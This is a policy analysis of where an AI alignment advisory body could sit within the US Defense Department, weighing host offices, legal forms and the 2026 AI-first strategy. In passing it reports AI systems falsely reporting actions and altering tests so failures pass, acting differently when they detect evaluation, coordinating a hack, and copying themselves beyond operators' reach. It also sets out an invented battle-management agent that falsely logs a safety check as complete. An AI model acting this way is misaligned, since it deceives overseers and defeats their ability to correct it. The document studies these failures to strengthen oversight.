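# Where in the US Defense Department an AI Alignment Advisory Body Could Sit

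## What the advisory body would do and which offices could host it

The US Department of Defense uses artificial intelligence on its office networks, in intelligence work and in the software with which commanders plan and direct operations. Its most capable models come from private companies, and even their developers cannot reliably predict how they will behave in every situation. An AI alignment advisory body would be a small group of security-cleared experts who examine these systems and warn the department when one might pursue unintended goals or escape human control. The group could not cancel a program or switch off a system, so its influence would depend largely on who read its warnings first and what that person had the power to do.

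The host office would charter the advisory body, pay for it, give it its questions and receive its reports. Four offices are plausible hosts: the immediate office of the Secretary and Deputy Secretary of Defense; the undersecretary for research and engineering, who is the department's chief technology officer; the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research; and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which leads the adoption of AI and which the department renamed the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026. The department has used "Department of War" as a secondary title since September 2025, and its recent documents carry that name.

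### Alignment and loss of control

Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues the objectives its developers and operators intend. Suppose the Army trains a logistics model to keep its units supplied, and scores the model by how few shortage reports come in. The model may learn to favor units that report promptly and send nothing to a unit whose radios are down. This could happen without any component failing, because the score counts reported shortages rather than actual ones.

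Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer reliably correct, restrict or shut down an AI system. For example, a cyber-defense program with administrator rights on a base's network could copy itself to a server outside the base and keep running there, where the operators cannot reach it, after they shut down the original. According to VentureBeat's summary, a government-commissioned report attributed loss of control to a lack of alignment and listed an AI system preventing its own shutdown as one of the signs.

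The department uses the term more loosely. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington policy institute, reports that the CDAO's lexicon defines alignment by whether a model's behavior represents human preferences or values. It also reports that the January 2026 strategy, which ordered the department to become "AI-first", uses the word without defining it. An advisory body would have to decide early which meaning to use in its warnings. The narrower meaning, which concerns intended objectives, is easier to check against a log.

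The armed forces have experience with unreliable machines, but they cannot verify neural networks the way they verify conventional software. In 1991, a software error in the timing system of a Patriot missile battery made it miss an incoming Scud, which killed 28 American soldiers in Dhahran. In 2003, Patriots shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three allied service members. Decades of investment in testing followed, and CNAS judges that testing reasonably effective for conventional software, because engineers can trace explicit rules and verify what the program will do. A neural network has no such rules to trace, because its behavior comes from as many as trillions of numbers adjusted during training.

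Misalignment is a further difficulty, and CNAS's account of it is the best argument for having specialists at all. Making a weak system more capable normally fixes it, but a targeting system that has learned to pick the wrong targets will get better at finding them. Testing can also miss the fault, because a system with the wrong objective may appear to behave correctly until conditions change. In one experiment that CNAS describes, researchers trained an agent to reach a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of an obstacle course. When they moved the coin, the agent still ran to the right. A misaligned system can also keep taking steps toward the same wrong end, whereas an unreliable one makes scattered mistakes that it may later correct. The misaligned system is also more likely to work against attempts to stop it.

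It is harder to establish how often this happens outside the laboratory. CNAS reported in March 2026 that misalignment had so far been more severe in experiments than in real use, and acknowledged that critics had reasonably called some of the experiments unrealistic. Two incidents that summer narrowed the gap between experiments and real use. Hundreds of isolated OpenAI agents used unsanctioned message boards to coordinate a large hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and another OpenAI agent got into the data portal of Australia's public healthcare system. Both incidents appear in *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, a page of policy memos from the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington research group. Neither involved a military system, but the department buys from the same small set of companies.

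### Why the advisers would need clearances

Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, told a House subcommittee in written testimony that the department's general AI platform, GenAI.mil, had drawn more than 1.4 million users in five months (Michael, 2026, *Science and Technology Posture*). The platform ran on a network for sensitive but unclassified information. Two weeks before the hearing, the department had announced agreements with eight American companies to bring AI to its Secret and Top Secret networks, where an expert without a clearance cannot see what a model does.

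Such an expert could still test the commercial version of the same model, but that would not be enough, partly because models increasingly behave as if they recognize a test. CNAS notes that in some of Anthropic's misalignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated more than 80 percent of the time that it might be under evaluation, compared with less than 10 percent for the previous model. When Anthropic dampened the internal features associated with this awareness, the model misbehaved more. Good conduct in an artificial test is therefore weak evidence of good conduct in a real headquarters, so someone has to observe the model there.

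Secrecy creates a second problem. Developers mostly train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, but military work requires withholding information from people without the right clearance, deceiving an enemy, and using force. If a model on a classified network conceals something, only a reviewer who knows its operators' orders can tell whether it did so because they told it to or because training rewarded concealment.

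A clearance makes an adviser eligible to see classified material, but the office that controls the material must also agree that the adviser needs to know it. A fully cleared adviser can therefore still go months without access. Clearance also makes the adviser dependent on the department, which can restrict access, and limits what the adviser can publish or tell colleagues.

### Proposals close to this one

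Nobody appears to have published a proposal for exactly this body. The closest is CNAS's recommendation that the government give technical experts security clearances in advance and keep them on standby through existing contracts with AI developers, so that it can call them up in a crisis. These experts would have no standing duty to look for problems, and many would work for the companies whose models had caused the crisis.

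Other ideas cover neighboring ground:

- One of the FAS memos would have the department assign independent research centers to check new models against classified benchmarks. Those benchmarks measure how dangerous a model's hacking abilities are, which is a different matter from whether it does what its operators want.
- *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) imagines the US government running its own project to build human-level AI, and puts continuous assessment of how hard alignment is proving among the project's top priorities.
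- A bipartisan Senate bill, which Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, described in October, would direct the Secretary to set new reporting requirements for the department's large AI contractors. It would bring in information without saying who should interpret it.

Without a detailed plan to assess, a comparison of host offices has to rely on each office's mandate and on how advisers and safety staff have fared there.

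### Four legal forms

The body could take any of four legal forms, which differ in who chooses its members, who funds it and who can shut it down.

| Form | Who appoints members | Who pays | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal advisory committee | The Secretary or Deputy Secretary | The department | The Secretary, or Congress if a statute created it |
| Contracted group such as JASON | The group itself | The sponsoring office, and other agencies that order studies | The sponsor, by dropping the contract |
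| Federally funded research center | The center's own management | The sponsoring agency, within a staffing limit that Congress sets | The sponsor, by ending the agreement |
| Internal committee of officials | The Secretary, or Congress by naming posts in law | The members' own offices | The Secretary, or Congress if a statute requires it |

A federal advisory committee is a panel including outside experts that an agency charters under the Federal Advisory Committee Act. It can hold closed sessions on classified subjects. The current example is the Science, Technology and Innovation Board, which the department formed in 2026 by merging two older boards. The department's top leadership must approve the charter whichever office the committee serves, even for a small DARPA panel. Even a longstanding committee can be ended, as the Navy's research advisory committee was (FAS 2019).

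JASON is an independent group of cleared academic scientists that has advised the government under contract since about 1960. Unlike many advisory panels, it insists on choosing its own members, which FAS (2020) said keeps officials from skewing its studies through appointments. FAS also noted that demand for such independent evaluations is limited. The group needs paying customers and an administrative home, which the nonprofit MITRE Corporation was providing at the time. The House added $3 million for JASON's overhead to the fiscal year 2021 defense bill. Having several customers has helped the group survive. Other agencies could also order studies under the Defense Department contract that expired in 2019, according to FAS's *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel*. When the department declined to renew it, the National Nuclear Security Administration moved to take it over.

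Federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, are institutions that universities or nonprofits run for a government sponsor. They already have secure buildings and cleared staff. Their agreements restrict outside work, so an AI company cannot influence a center by becoming its customer. Each center must fully disclose its activities to its sponsor, which also funds it. The centers are therefore independent of the companies but much less independent of the department, and independence from the department may matter more for an alignment warning. Congress also caps the department's use of these centers at 6,053 staff-years of technical work. The FAS memo's rough guess is that assessing frontier models would take 38 to 58 of them.

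A committee of officials would need no new clearances and its members would have real authority, but they would also be running the programs under review. Congress required the creation of one such group, the AI Futures Steering Committee, in the defense law for fiscal year 2026 to develop policy for governing advanced AI. Its basis in statute gives it some protection against sudden abolition. Secretary Pete Hegseth's memorandum of January 9, 2026, *Transforming the Defense Innovation Ecosystem to Accelerate Warfighting Advantage* (Department of War, 2026), abolished two innovation groups and a council of technology officers, effective immediately, and replaced them with a single group under the undersecretary for research and engineering.

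### The hosts and the chain above them

As of December 2026 the lines of authority that concern the advisory body run like this:

```
Secretary and Deputy Secretary of Defense    (possible host)
 |
 +-- Undersecretary for research and engineering    (possible host)
 |     +-- DARPA    (possible host)
 |     +-- CDAO     (possible host)
 |
 +-- Army, Navy and Air Force departments
 |     +-- offices that buy and field systems
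 |
 +-- Team setting up the Autonomous Warfare Command
```

The Secretary's office is the only one of the four with authority over everything else in the diagram.

By statute (govinfo), the undersecretary for research and engineering is chief technology officer and supervises all defense research and engineering, subject to the Secretary's authority, direction and control. *DOD Directive 5137.02* (2020) sets out the post's responsibilities, and the Congressional Research Service (2024) describes its holder as reporting directly to the Secretary. In a January 2026 speech reported by Breaking Defense, Secretary Hegseth said that Michael, the current undersecretary, would brief him "face-to-face every day" on the technology competition and would have "the decision authority".

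The January 9 memorandum describes DARPA's task as creating and preventing strategic surprise by showing what is possible before adversaries know it exists. It also makes the CDAO a supplier of AI and data infrastructure to the rest of the department. The CDAO describes its mission as accelerating the department's adoption of data, analytics and AI.

Both agencies answer to the undersecretary. Michael testified that they were "aligned under my purview", and the Department of War's *Overhaul of the DoW’s Innovation Ecosystem* places them in a single group under that office. The January memorandum confirmed an existing arrangement for DARPA, but the CDAO had reported to the Deputy Secretary until August 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). So three of the four candidates are in the undersecretary's organization,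 and the fourth, the Secretary's office, is above it in the same chain. Choosing DARPA over the CDAO would change the advisers' colleagues, their access and who reads their work first, but the undersecretary would still be between them and the Secretary.

The CDAO's reporting line to the undersecretary is well documented up to the office's renaming, but less clear since. The department's announcement, carried by Newsroom America as *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026), promised that existing programs would continue uninterrupted and did not mention a new superior. However, *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the office's website now lists only its head and principal deputy, and that spokespersons did not supply a current organizational chart, so who holds the other posts is no longer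 public.

A good deal of military AI also lies outside the undersecretary's chain of command. Hegseth wrote in the January memorandum that program offices "own the last mile", and the executives in charge of those offices report through the military services' acquisition chiefs. The drone effort has a separate reporting line. The two leaders of the team creating a new Autonomous Warfare Command, which is due to begin operating by October 2027, report directly to Hegseth (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

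### A test case and the stages of a warning

An invented case helps compare the possible hosts. In a classified exercise, a headquarters uses a battle-management agent, an AI system that carries out long, multi-step tasks and calls on other software as it goes. The agent collects sensor reports, proposes which unit should engage which target, and sends each proposal to an officer for approval. Before each proposal, it must check that no friendly aircraft is nearby. The data feed for that check fails several times, but the agent marks the check as complete and continues, so the officers see no sign of the failures. An expert from the advisory body compares the agent's log with the data feed's log, finds the mismatch, and recommends retraining the agent and adding an independent monitor. Both changes together would delay fielding by four months.

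The behavior in the exercise is invented, but real models have done similar things. CNAS cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-5, in tests built to resemble real conversations, sometimes reported actions it had not performed, and Anthropic's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 occasionally altered tests so that a failed coding task looked like a success. The alignment problem in the exercise is the false record rather than the broken feed, which is ordinary unreliability. The false record affects control because officers cannot correct a failure they cannot see. The stakes are deliberately moderate. Nobody has died, the agent is useful, and four months is long enough for a program's managers to resist.

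To change anything, the warning has to get through six stages, and these are the criteria for comparing the hosts.

The expert first needs access to the logs from the exercise, and probably technical help from the company that built the model. An office that runs the system already has the logs, but any other office has to request them from the people whose schedule is at risk.

An advisory group usually answers the questions its sponsor asks. If the sponsor asks whether the agent speeds up targeting, the honest answer may be yes, and the false entries may never come up. A group that can open its own inquiries is in a much stronger position, so the host's willingness to put that authority in the charter matters more than its general enthusiasm for safety.

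The finding itself requires specialist knowledge, because an obvious remedy can make matters worse. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitors can sometimes catch deceptive intentions there. CNAS warns that if the government penalizes models for showing deceptive reasoning, developers may train them to stop showing it. In the test case, punishing the agent for every false entry that testers discover might teach it to make ones they miss. A panel of general defense experts could easily recommend such punishment.

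The official who first receives the report can forward it, send it back for more evidence, or hold it until the fielding date has passed. That decision depends heavily on whether the official is also responsible for meeting the date.

The official with power to act may be someone else again, depending on who owns the agent. If it runs on the Maven Smart System, the command-and-control platform that Palantir built and the CDAO manages, the CDAO could delay it. If the Air Force bought it, the decision belongs to an Air Force acquisition executive. The undersecretary, who sets technical direction for the whole department, would have influence but no clear power to stop the fielding. If it belongs to the drone effort, the decision goes to the Secretary. Only the Secretary and the Deputy Secretary stand above all of these officials, so placing the body at the top has an advantage on this criterion,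 provided that someone there has time to read the report.

Finally, if the official refuses, the advisers would need a right to take the finding higher without that official's permission. The department's recent history shows that such a right is harder to remove when it is set in law. Senior defense officials reportedly said that reporting through the research and engineering undersecretary had impeded the influence of the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces. Congress responded in the defense law for fiscal year 2024 by ordering that the unit's director report to the Secretary "without intervening authority". When Hegseth put the unit under the undersecretary's supervision in a January 2026 memorandum, he had to leave that direct line in place because only Congress could remove it. The same memorandum withdrew the separate standing that a January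 2025 order had given the director of the Strategic Capabilities Office, which finds new uses for existing weapons. Hegseth could cancel that order without Congress.

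## The department's order to adopt AI quickly

All four possible hosts have to carry out the January 2026 strategy, so any official who received the test-case warning would weigh it against the strategy's deadlines. Secretary Hegseth issued the strategy on January 9 in a six-page memorandum (Department of War, 2026). Much of the memorandum consists of specific instructions, each with a responsible official and often a date.

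### Projects, deadlines and money

Hegseth started seven "pace-setting projects". Three concern warfighting. In Swarm Forge, elite units and technology companies look for new ways to fight with AI. Agent Network develops AI agents for battle management, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", and Ender's Foundry develops AI-enabled simulations. Two concern intelligence. Open Arsenal aims to turn technical intelligence into weapons within hours, and Project Grant applies AI to deterrence. The other two serve the whole workforce. GenAI.mil gives three million personnel access to commercial models, and Enterprise Agents produces a playbook for using agents in office work. The agent in the test case would clearly fit within Agent Network.

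Each project has a single leader, who must demonstrate progress every month to the Deputy Secretary and the undersecretary for research and engineering. The leaders had six months, until July 9, to hold a first demonstration with the intended users. Every military department, combatant command and defense agency also had to pick at least three projects to follow soon after. The CDAO ranks those "by speed and impact" and reports on them monthly to the same two officials. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reported in August that the department had missed the July deadline and had said nothing about the projects' status. The monthly reports still matter to an advisory body because they determine what senior officials hear about. The Deputy Secretary would learn every month how quickly the test-case agent was moving toward deployment, but would learn about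 its false log entries only if someone chose to raise them.

Hegseth also told the CDAO to arrange deliveries with AI companies so that the department can deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release. He made this "a primary procurement criterion" for future models. Deployment has been much slower, although an official said on August 31 that the department was "moving at wartime speed" (Vincent 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). Hegseth said in a January speech that xAI's Grok would go live on GenAI.mil later that month (Lopez, the department's reporter, in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*), but it arrived on August 31, together with OpenAI's ChatGPT (Vincent 2026).

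The 30-day rule has therefore been a target so far, though it leaves less time for testing. In the test case, the expert's remedy takes four months. At the pace Hegseth wants, a newer model could replace the current one before the retraining was finished, and someone would then have to repeat the expert's examination on the new model.

The CDAO had to create two sets of metrics. The first, which goes into the monthly reports, measures how quickly the projects deploy systems and how long their operating cycles take. The second measures how much people use a system and what it contributes to the mission, and Hegseth wrote that future funding decisions will rest "principally" on it. Mission impact could in theory include harm, but Hegseth left the CDAO to decide how to measure impact. The false entries might even improve the agent's figures, since a proposal reaches the officer sooner when the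 agent does not wait for a working data feed. A commander who withdrew the agent while engineers repaired it could also put the exercise's budget at risk, because exercises that do not "meaningfully incorporate" AI face a funding review.

One instruction could help the advisers get data. Hegseth authorized the CDAO to order the release of any department data to cleared users with a valid purpose, within security guidelines. An office that refuses a CDAO request must justify the refusal to the research and engineering undersecretary within seven days. Hegseth wrote the instruction for developers and operators, but it would also cover a cleared adviser asking for the exercise logs if the CDAO accepted a safety review as a valid purpose.

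### What "imperfect alignment" means

In a much-quoted sentence of the strategy, Hegseth told the department that the dangers of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not say which sense of alignment he meant. If he meant the technical sense, which is whether a system pursues its intended objective, he accepted that the department would field some systems that pursue the wrong one.

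The Chief Digital and AI Office's lexicon instead defines alignment in terms of human preferences or values, and an alignment problem as a model's responses not matching "human moral or aesthetic preferences". The office lists both terms under ethics and governance. Under these definitions, Hegseth was mostly accepting biased or distasteful answers, which a commander might reasonably tolerate in exchange for a faster tool. A false entry in a safety log does not fit the definition of an alignment problem well.

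Hegseth may instead have meant that offices should stop waiting until everyone agrees, and not have been writing about the behavior of models. The word's other two appearances in the memorandum concern policy documents: the strategy is "aligned with" the President's AI Action Plan, and the CDAO must make sure that existing guidance "aligns with" the strategy. The disputed sentence comes in a paragraph about cycle times and adoption rates.

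The technical reading is hard to dismiss in a memorandum about AI models, but the text does not confirm it. The text also does not specify how large a misalignment risk would justify a delay. An official with the test-case report could cite the sentence and still field the agent on time. An adviser could answer that a false safety record is a serious failure, well beyond "imperfect". Advisers would do better to leave the disputed word out of the warning and write that officers cannot tell whether friendly aircraft are nearby.

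### Responsible AI and the companies' own limits

After adopting ethical principles for AI in 2020, the department began a program called Responsible AI to make its AI safe, lawful and trustworthy. Hegseth narrowed the term. The department must not use models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers, and it must use models free from company policies that may limit lawful military applications. In his January speech, he defined Responsible AI as "objectively truthful AI capabilities, employed securely and within the laws" that govern the department. The CDAO had 90 days to create benchmarks for objectivity, and it must bring all existing AI guidance into line with the memorandum.

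As Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) pointed out, the strategy does not mention ethical use, yet Hegseth did not rescind the department's existing policy on human control of autonomous weapons. Commanders have to reconcile the two. The new definition includes truthfulness but omits reliability and testing, which would concern an alignment expert most. An adviser could argue that an agent is being untruthful when it records a check it never completed. This stretches the definition, since Hegseth was worried about ideology in chatbot answers, but it is the best argument an adviser can draw from it.

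The undersecretary for acquisition and sustainment had 180 days, until July 8, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Tillipman (2026), who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, explains in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that the language effectively removes any restriction a company imposes beyond what the law requires. Tillipman argues that Hegseth's wording can also cover safeguards inside the model, such as a refusal to carry out certain requests. OpenAI says its agreement with the department lets it run and update its own classifiers, programs that screen how people use a model. It is unclear which term of the agreement prevails if a classifier blocks a lawful use. The same demand for unrestricted use led to the department's dispute with Anthropic.

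These terms would affect some of the advisers' remedies more than others. A monitor that compares the agent's log with the data feed's log wouldn't stop officers from doing anything lawful, so it should cause no conflict. If the company trained the agent to refuse to propose any target while the feed is down, the department could object that this constrains lawful use.

### How the Barrier Removal Board works

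The undersecretary for research and engineering sets up the Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly to clear what Hegseth calls "blockers". These include rules on data sharing, contracting, hiring, testing and certification, as well as authorizations to operate, the security approvals software needs before it can run on a network. Hegseth also lists "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which could describe almost any safeguard.

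The Board can waive a rule that no statute requires. It escalates matters it cannot resolve, and Hegseth said in the January speech that such cases go to the Deputy Secretary. The Deputy Secretary can overrule a reluctant office but cannot set aside a law, so a statutory obstacle remains until Congress changes the law.

The memorandum creates the Board in a single sentence that names no members, sets no procedure and does not require the Board to publish waivers or give reasons. Tillipman also noted that the strategy does not mention compensating controls, which are protections that replace the ones the Board waives (WashingtonExec, 2026). The undersecretary also has the CTO Action Group, which replaced three older innovation bodies in January and must also clear "bureaucratic blockers", according to *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a summary for contractors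 by the law firm Holland & Knight. The undersecretary is responsible for both groups and supervises three of the four possible hosts for the advisory body.

Suppose that the Air Force owns the test-case agent, accepts the expert's advice, and makes the independent monitor a condition for fielding the agent. No statute contains that condition, so the Board could waive it at its next monthly meeting, and a four-month delay would span about four meetings. The Board could also waive a charter provision that lets the advisers see logs, or a department policy that requires programs to consult them before fielding a system. Moving the advisory body to another host would not solve this, because these requirements would still not be in law.

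Congress has already put some safeguards beyond the Board's reach. According to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a commentary on the annual defense law, a provision for fiscal year 2026 requires a team led by the CDAO to develop a standard way of assessing AI models by June 2027 and to assess the department's major AI systems by January 2028. Systems that have fewer than 500 users a year or are still in research or testing do not count as major. An agent that one headquarters was trying out in a classified exercise would probably not be assessed, although it might be among the department's riskiest systems.

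In another provision, Congress told the department to write security standards for AI contractors and to weigh the drawbacks of slowing development against the benefit of reducing security risks. Basumallik and colleagues contrast this duty with Hegseth's sentence on alignment, in which he states the result of such a weighing in advance.

A third provision could serve as a model for the advisory body. Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomous weapons, requires senior officials to review certain weapons before development and again before fielding. The Deputy Secretary can waive the directive's requirements for urgent military need, but Congress now requires written notice within 30 days, with the reasons and expected duration. Congress could similarly let the department reject the advisers' recommendations but require it to report each rejection.

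The Board cannot waive a safeguard set in law, but officials may still fail to carry it out. Kane and Chaudhry found that the department had not set up any of three bodies authorized in the same defense law: the assessment team, a testing sandbox and a governance subcommittee. The deadlines for all three had passed.

### The reasons for speed and the critics' answers

Hegseth's main reason for speed is competition. He expects military AI to remain a race for the foreseeable future, and Undersecretary Michael said "Speed defines victory in the AI era", according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. The memorandum refers only to adversaries, without naming China, but Defense One noted that China and Russia were both speeding up their adoption.

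Hegseth also complained in the January speech that two decades of operational data lay "stranded" in separate programs where engineers and operators could not use it. In March, Michael said that restrictions in Biden-era AI contracts had threatened to paralyze military missions while they were under way, Mike Stone of Reuters reported.

The complaint about bureaucracy is well founded. Kane and Chaudhry, who criticize the strategy, call removing these barriers long overdue. A single authorization to operate can take 12 to 18 months, while models change every few weeks, so reviewers often approve a version that is already obsolete. In a mid-2026 survey of department decision-makers, none reported a wait of less than six months.

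Kane and Chaudhry object to treating every kind of review as the same obstacle. Hegseth put both authorizations to operate and capability evaluations on his list of blockers, but they serve different purposes. Reviewers use an authorization to decide whether software would endanger the network it runs on, and an evaluation to check whether the software does what the company claims and how it fails. Kane and Chaudhry would speed up authorizations with provisional approvals and continuous monitoring, and keep capability evaluation as a separate check that nobody may relax. This distinction is the most useful part of their criticism for an alignment adviser, because the department could gain most of the time it wants without changing the test that would reveal the false log entries.

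Recent operations support arguments both for and against adopting AI quickly. Kane and Chaudhry report that US Central Command relied on Anthropic's Claude, running inside the Maven Smart System, to produce and rank about 1,000 targets on the first day of the 2026 campaign against Iran. That was more than double the tempo at the opening of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. They add that nobody can say how many of the system's object identifications were correct. In the latest public test results, from 2024, Maven identified objects correctly 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts.

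They also argue that hasty evaluation is self-defeating, because operators stop using systems they do not trust. This argument is persuasive for a tool that makes obvious mistakes, but less so for the test case, where the officers trust the agent because its records look complete. The same problem affects Hegseth's call for rapid iteration in which failure "accelerates learning", because people can learn only from failures they notice. An advisory body could be useful even to a department committed to speed, because it would look for failures that rapid use does not reveal.

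### Changes since January

The most important change came on June 5, when President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced a Biden-era memorandum on AI in national security. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described this as a shift from putting governance first to putting adoption first. Trump told agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available "without delay", but the 30-day figure still comes from Hegseth.

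Trump also ordered agencies to ensure that the AI they adopt is designed to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defined each word. Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behavior so that it pursues given objectives, which is close to the technical meaning of alignment. Controllability is the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and correct it when necessary. The test-case agent is not controllable by this definition, because officers cannot monitor a check whose record is false. Advisers can now use the President's definitions to describe the problem that Hegseth's memorandum left vague.

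Kane and Chaudhry note that Trump named no office to perform this assurance work and directed no money to it. But the memorandum required an update of Directive 3000.09 by September 3, and standard testing methods and a joint strategy for AI risk management by October 3. Agencies also had until October 3 to begin setting up a reserve of AI experts from outside government, from which an advisory body might recruit.

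Another clause could delay a repair. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system that the forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This protects troops from losing a tool during an operation. But a developer who found the fault in the test-case agent would need the government's approval to correct it, so an official who wanted to keep to the schedule could delay the correction as well as the warning.

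*U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) interprets the memorandum, together with a June executive order on AI security, as a move toward a more cautious stance. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the civil-liberties group EPIC, says the memorandum "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy. The new definitions fit Klare's reading, but without an office responsible for them, their effect depends on whoever chooses to apply them.

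In September, Trump ordered agencies to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence" in official documents, websites and job titles, which led to the CDAO's new name. Vincent reported that the new term does not change existing AI regulations, and that changing them would take legislation.

The June memorandum protects some safeguards better than a department policy does, because the Board's authority comes from Hegseth, who cannot excuse the department from an order of the President. An adviser who could show that a monitor was necessary to keep an agent controllable would have a stronger case against a waiver.

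| Where the safeguard is written | Example | Who can remove it |
|---|---|---|
| A program's own conditions for fielding | The monitor in the test case | The program's managers or the Barrier Removal Board |
| A department directive | Reviews of autonomous weapons under Directive 3000.09 | The Secretary; the Deputy Secretary can waive them in urgent cases |
| A presidential memorandum | The requirement that AI be designed to be controllable | The President |
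| A statute | Notice to Congress when the department waives Directive 3000.09 | Congress |

The department would still judge for itself whether an agent was controllable, and the memorandum gives nobody a right to challenge that judgment in court. The memorandum's protection also lasts only as long as a President wants it to, as the fate of the Biden memorandum shows.

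## Placing the body in the Secretary's office

The main advantage of the Secretary's office is that the Secretary and Deputy Secretary can overrule every other office that builds, buys or runs AI, whereas DARPA would have to persuade both the Air Force and the CDAO to act on a warning.

An official who wants to skip the reviews that Directive 3000.09 requires for autonomous weapons already has to ask the Deputy Secretary. If the alignment advisers worked for the Deputy Secretary, their findings could be available when such a request came in.

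The department's leaders also rely on these systems. In *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026), the head of the CDAO, told a House subcommittee in May that Maven gave everyone from forward-deployed operators to the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the President a single shared view of operations. If the test-case agent ran on Maven, its false record of a completed safety check could appear in the view those leaders use to follow a war.

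The main difficulty is that the advisers would be asking Secretary Hegseth to slow down a strategy he wrote. "It's AI-first with everything we do," he told the Senate Armed Services Committee, according to the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'*. The Deputy Secretary receives the monthly progress reports on the pace-setting projects and settles the disputes that the Barrier Removal Board cannot. Advisers in this office would work for the two people who have the most power to stop a system and are the most publicly committed to fielding it.

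### The AI Futures Steering Committee

Congress has already required one committee on advanced AI at this level, in a provision listed in AGORA's online archive of AI laws as *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025). Congress gave the Secretary until April 1, 2026, to set up the committee, and made the Deputy Secretary and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff its co-chairs.

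By law, thirteen posts have seats: the co-chairs, the second-ranking officers of the five military services and the National Guard Bureau, four undersecretaries, and the head of the CDAO. The Secretary may add people from elsewhere in the department and from "innovation centers within the defense innovation ecosystem". Congress defined an innovation ecosystem as a network that includes companies and universities, so an outside scientist might get a seat that way, but only if the Secretary chose to add one.

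The committee's first duty is to write policy for AI systems more advanced than any that exist, including artificial general intelligence. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* uses IBM's description of that term as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive abilities across any task. The committee also has to forecast how the technology will develop, study what adversaries are doing with it, and consider how it would affect commanders. Its last duty, the closest to the concern of an alignment body, is to write a strategy for adopting advanced AI that covers "the capability for humans to override artificial intelligence" through technical or other controls.

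However, Congress did not ask the committee to examine particular systems. The test-case agent already exists, so the first duty would not cover it, and the strategy would deal with override in general terms. The committee also has no power to delay a program, although several of its members could in their own jobs.

The committee would not supply the experts either. A member such as the Army vice chief of staff will not personally compare an agent's log with a data feed's log, and Congress provided no staff or budget for anyone else to do it. Basumallik and colleagues expect that busy members may delegate the work to subordinates with less authority, who might draft a report that satisfies Congress and put off the harder disagreements. A cleared alignment body could do the committee's technical work and bring it specific findings, but some existing office would have to pay for the body.

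The Deputy Secretary must send the committee's findings to Congress by January 31, 2027, and publish the unclassified part. Advisers who worked for the committee could therefore report a finding to Congress if the Deputy Secretary agreed to include it. The committee's legal authority ends on December 31, 2027, one day before the department's deadline for assessing its major AI systems. A Secretary could keep the committee running after that date, but this law would not require it.

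It is unclear whether the committee exists. As of June 30, 2026, Basumallik and colleagues had found no public sign that the department had set it up or that it had met, and no public report of a meeting seems to have appeared by early December. The department does not have to announce either event, so the committee may be meeting privately. Stanley did not mention it in written testimony six weeks after the April deadline, although the head of the CDAO is a member by law.

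One senator, Indiana Republican Jim Banks, asked about the committee in a March 3 letter to Hegseth, reproduced in the Office of Senator Banks' *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon's U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026). He requested a staff briefing within 60 days and suggested six areas of study, nearly all of them about China. They include how far Chinese models lag behind American ones, whether the United States could detect secret Chinese data centers, and how China might sabotage or "poison" American models. The poisoning question is relevant to alignment because a model that an adversary has tampered with may pursue the adversary's aims. Banks also asked whether AI could speed up its own development so much that one country gained a lasting lead. None of the questions is about whether the department could lose control of its own systems, and if Congress is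 the committee's main source of pressure, that pressure is currently focused on China.

### Quarterly meetings and fast releases

The committee must meet at least once every three months, while Hegseth wants new models deployed within 30 days of their public release. A model released the day after a meeting could therefore be in use for about two months before the committee meets again.

| Day | Event |
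|---|---|
| 0 | The committee meets |
| 1 | A company releases a new model |
| 31 | The department reaches its 30-day target and fields the model |
| 91 | The committee meets again |

The forces would have used the model for about 60 days before the committee could discuss it. In that time, a new model on GenAI.mil could reach more than a million people. Stanley said in May that the platform had deployed over 60,000 AI agents across the department.

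Findings would also have to wait for the next quarterly meeting. If experts are equally likely to discover a fault at any point in the quarter, the average wait would be about 45 days, which is more than a third of the four months needed for the repair in the test case.

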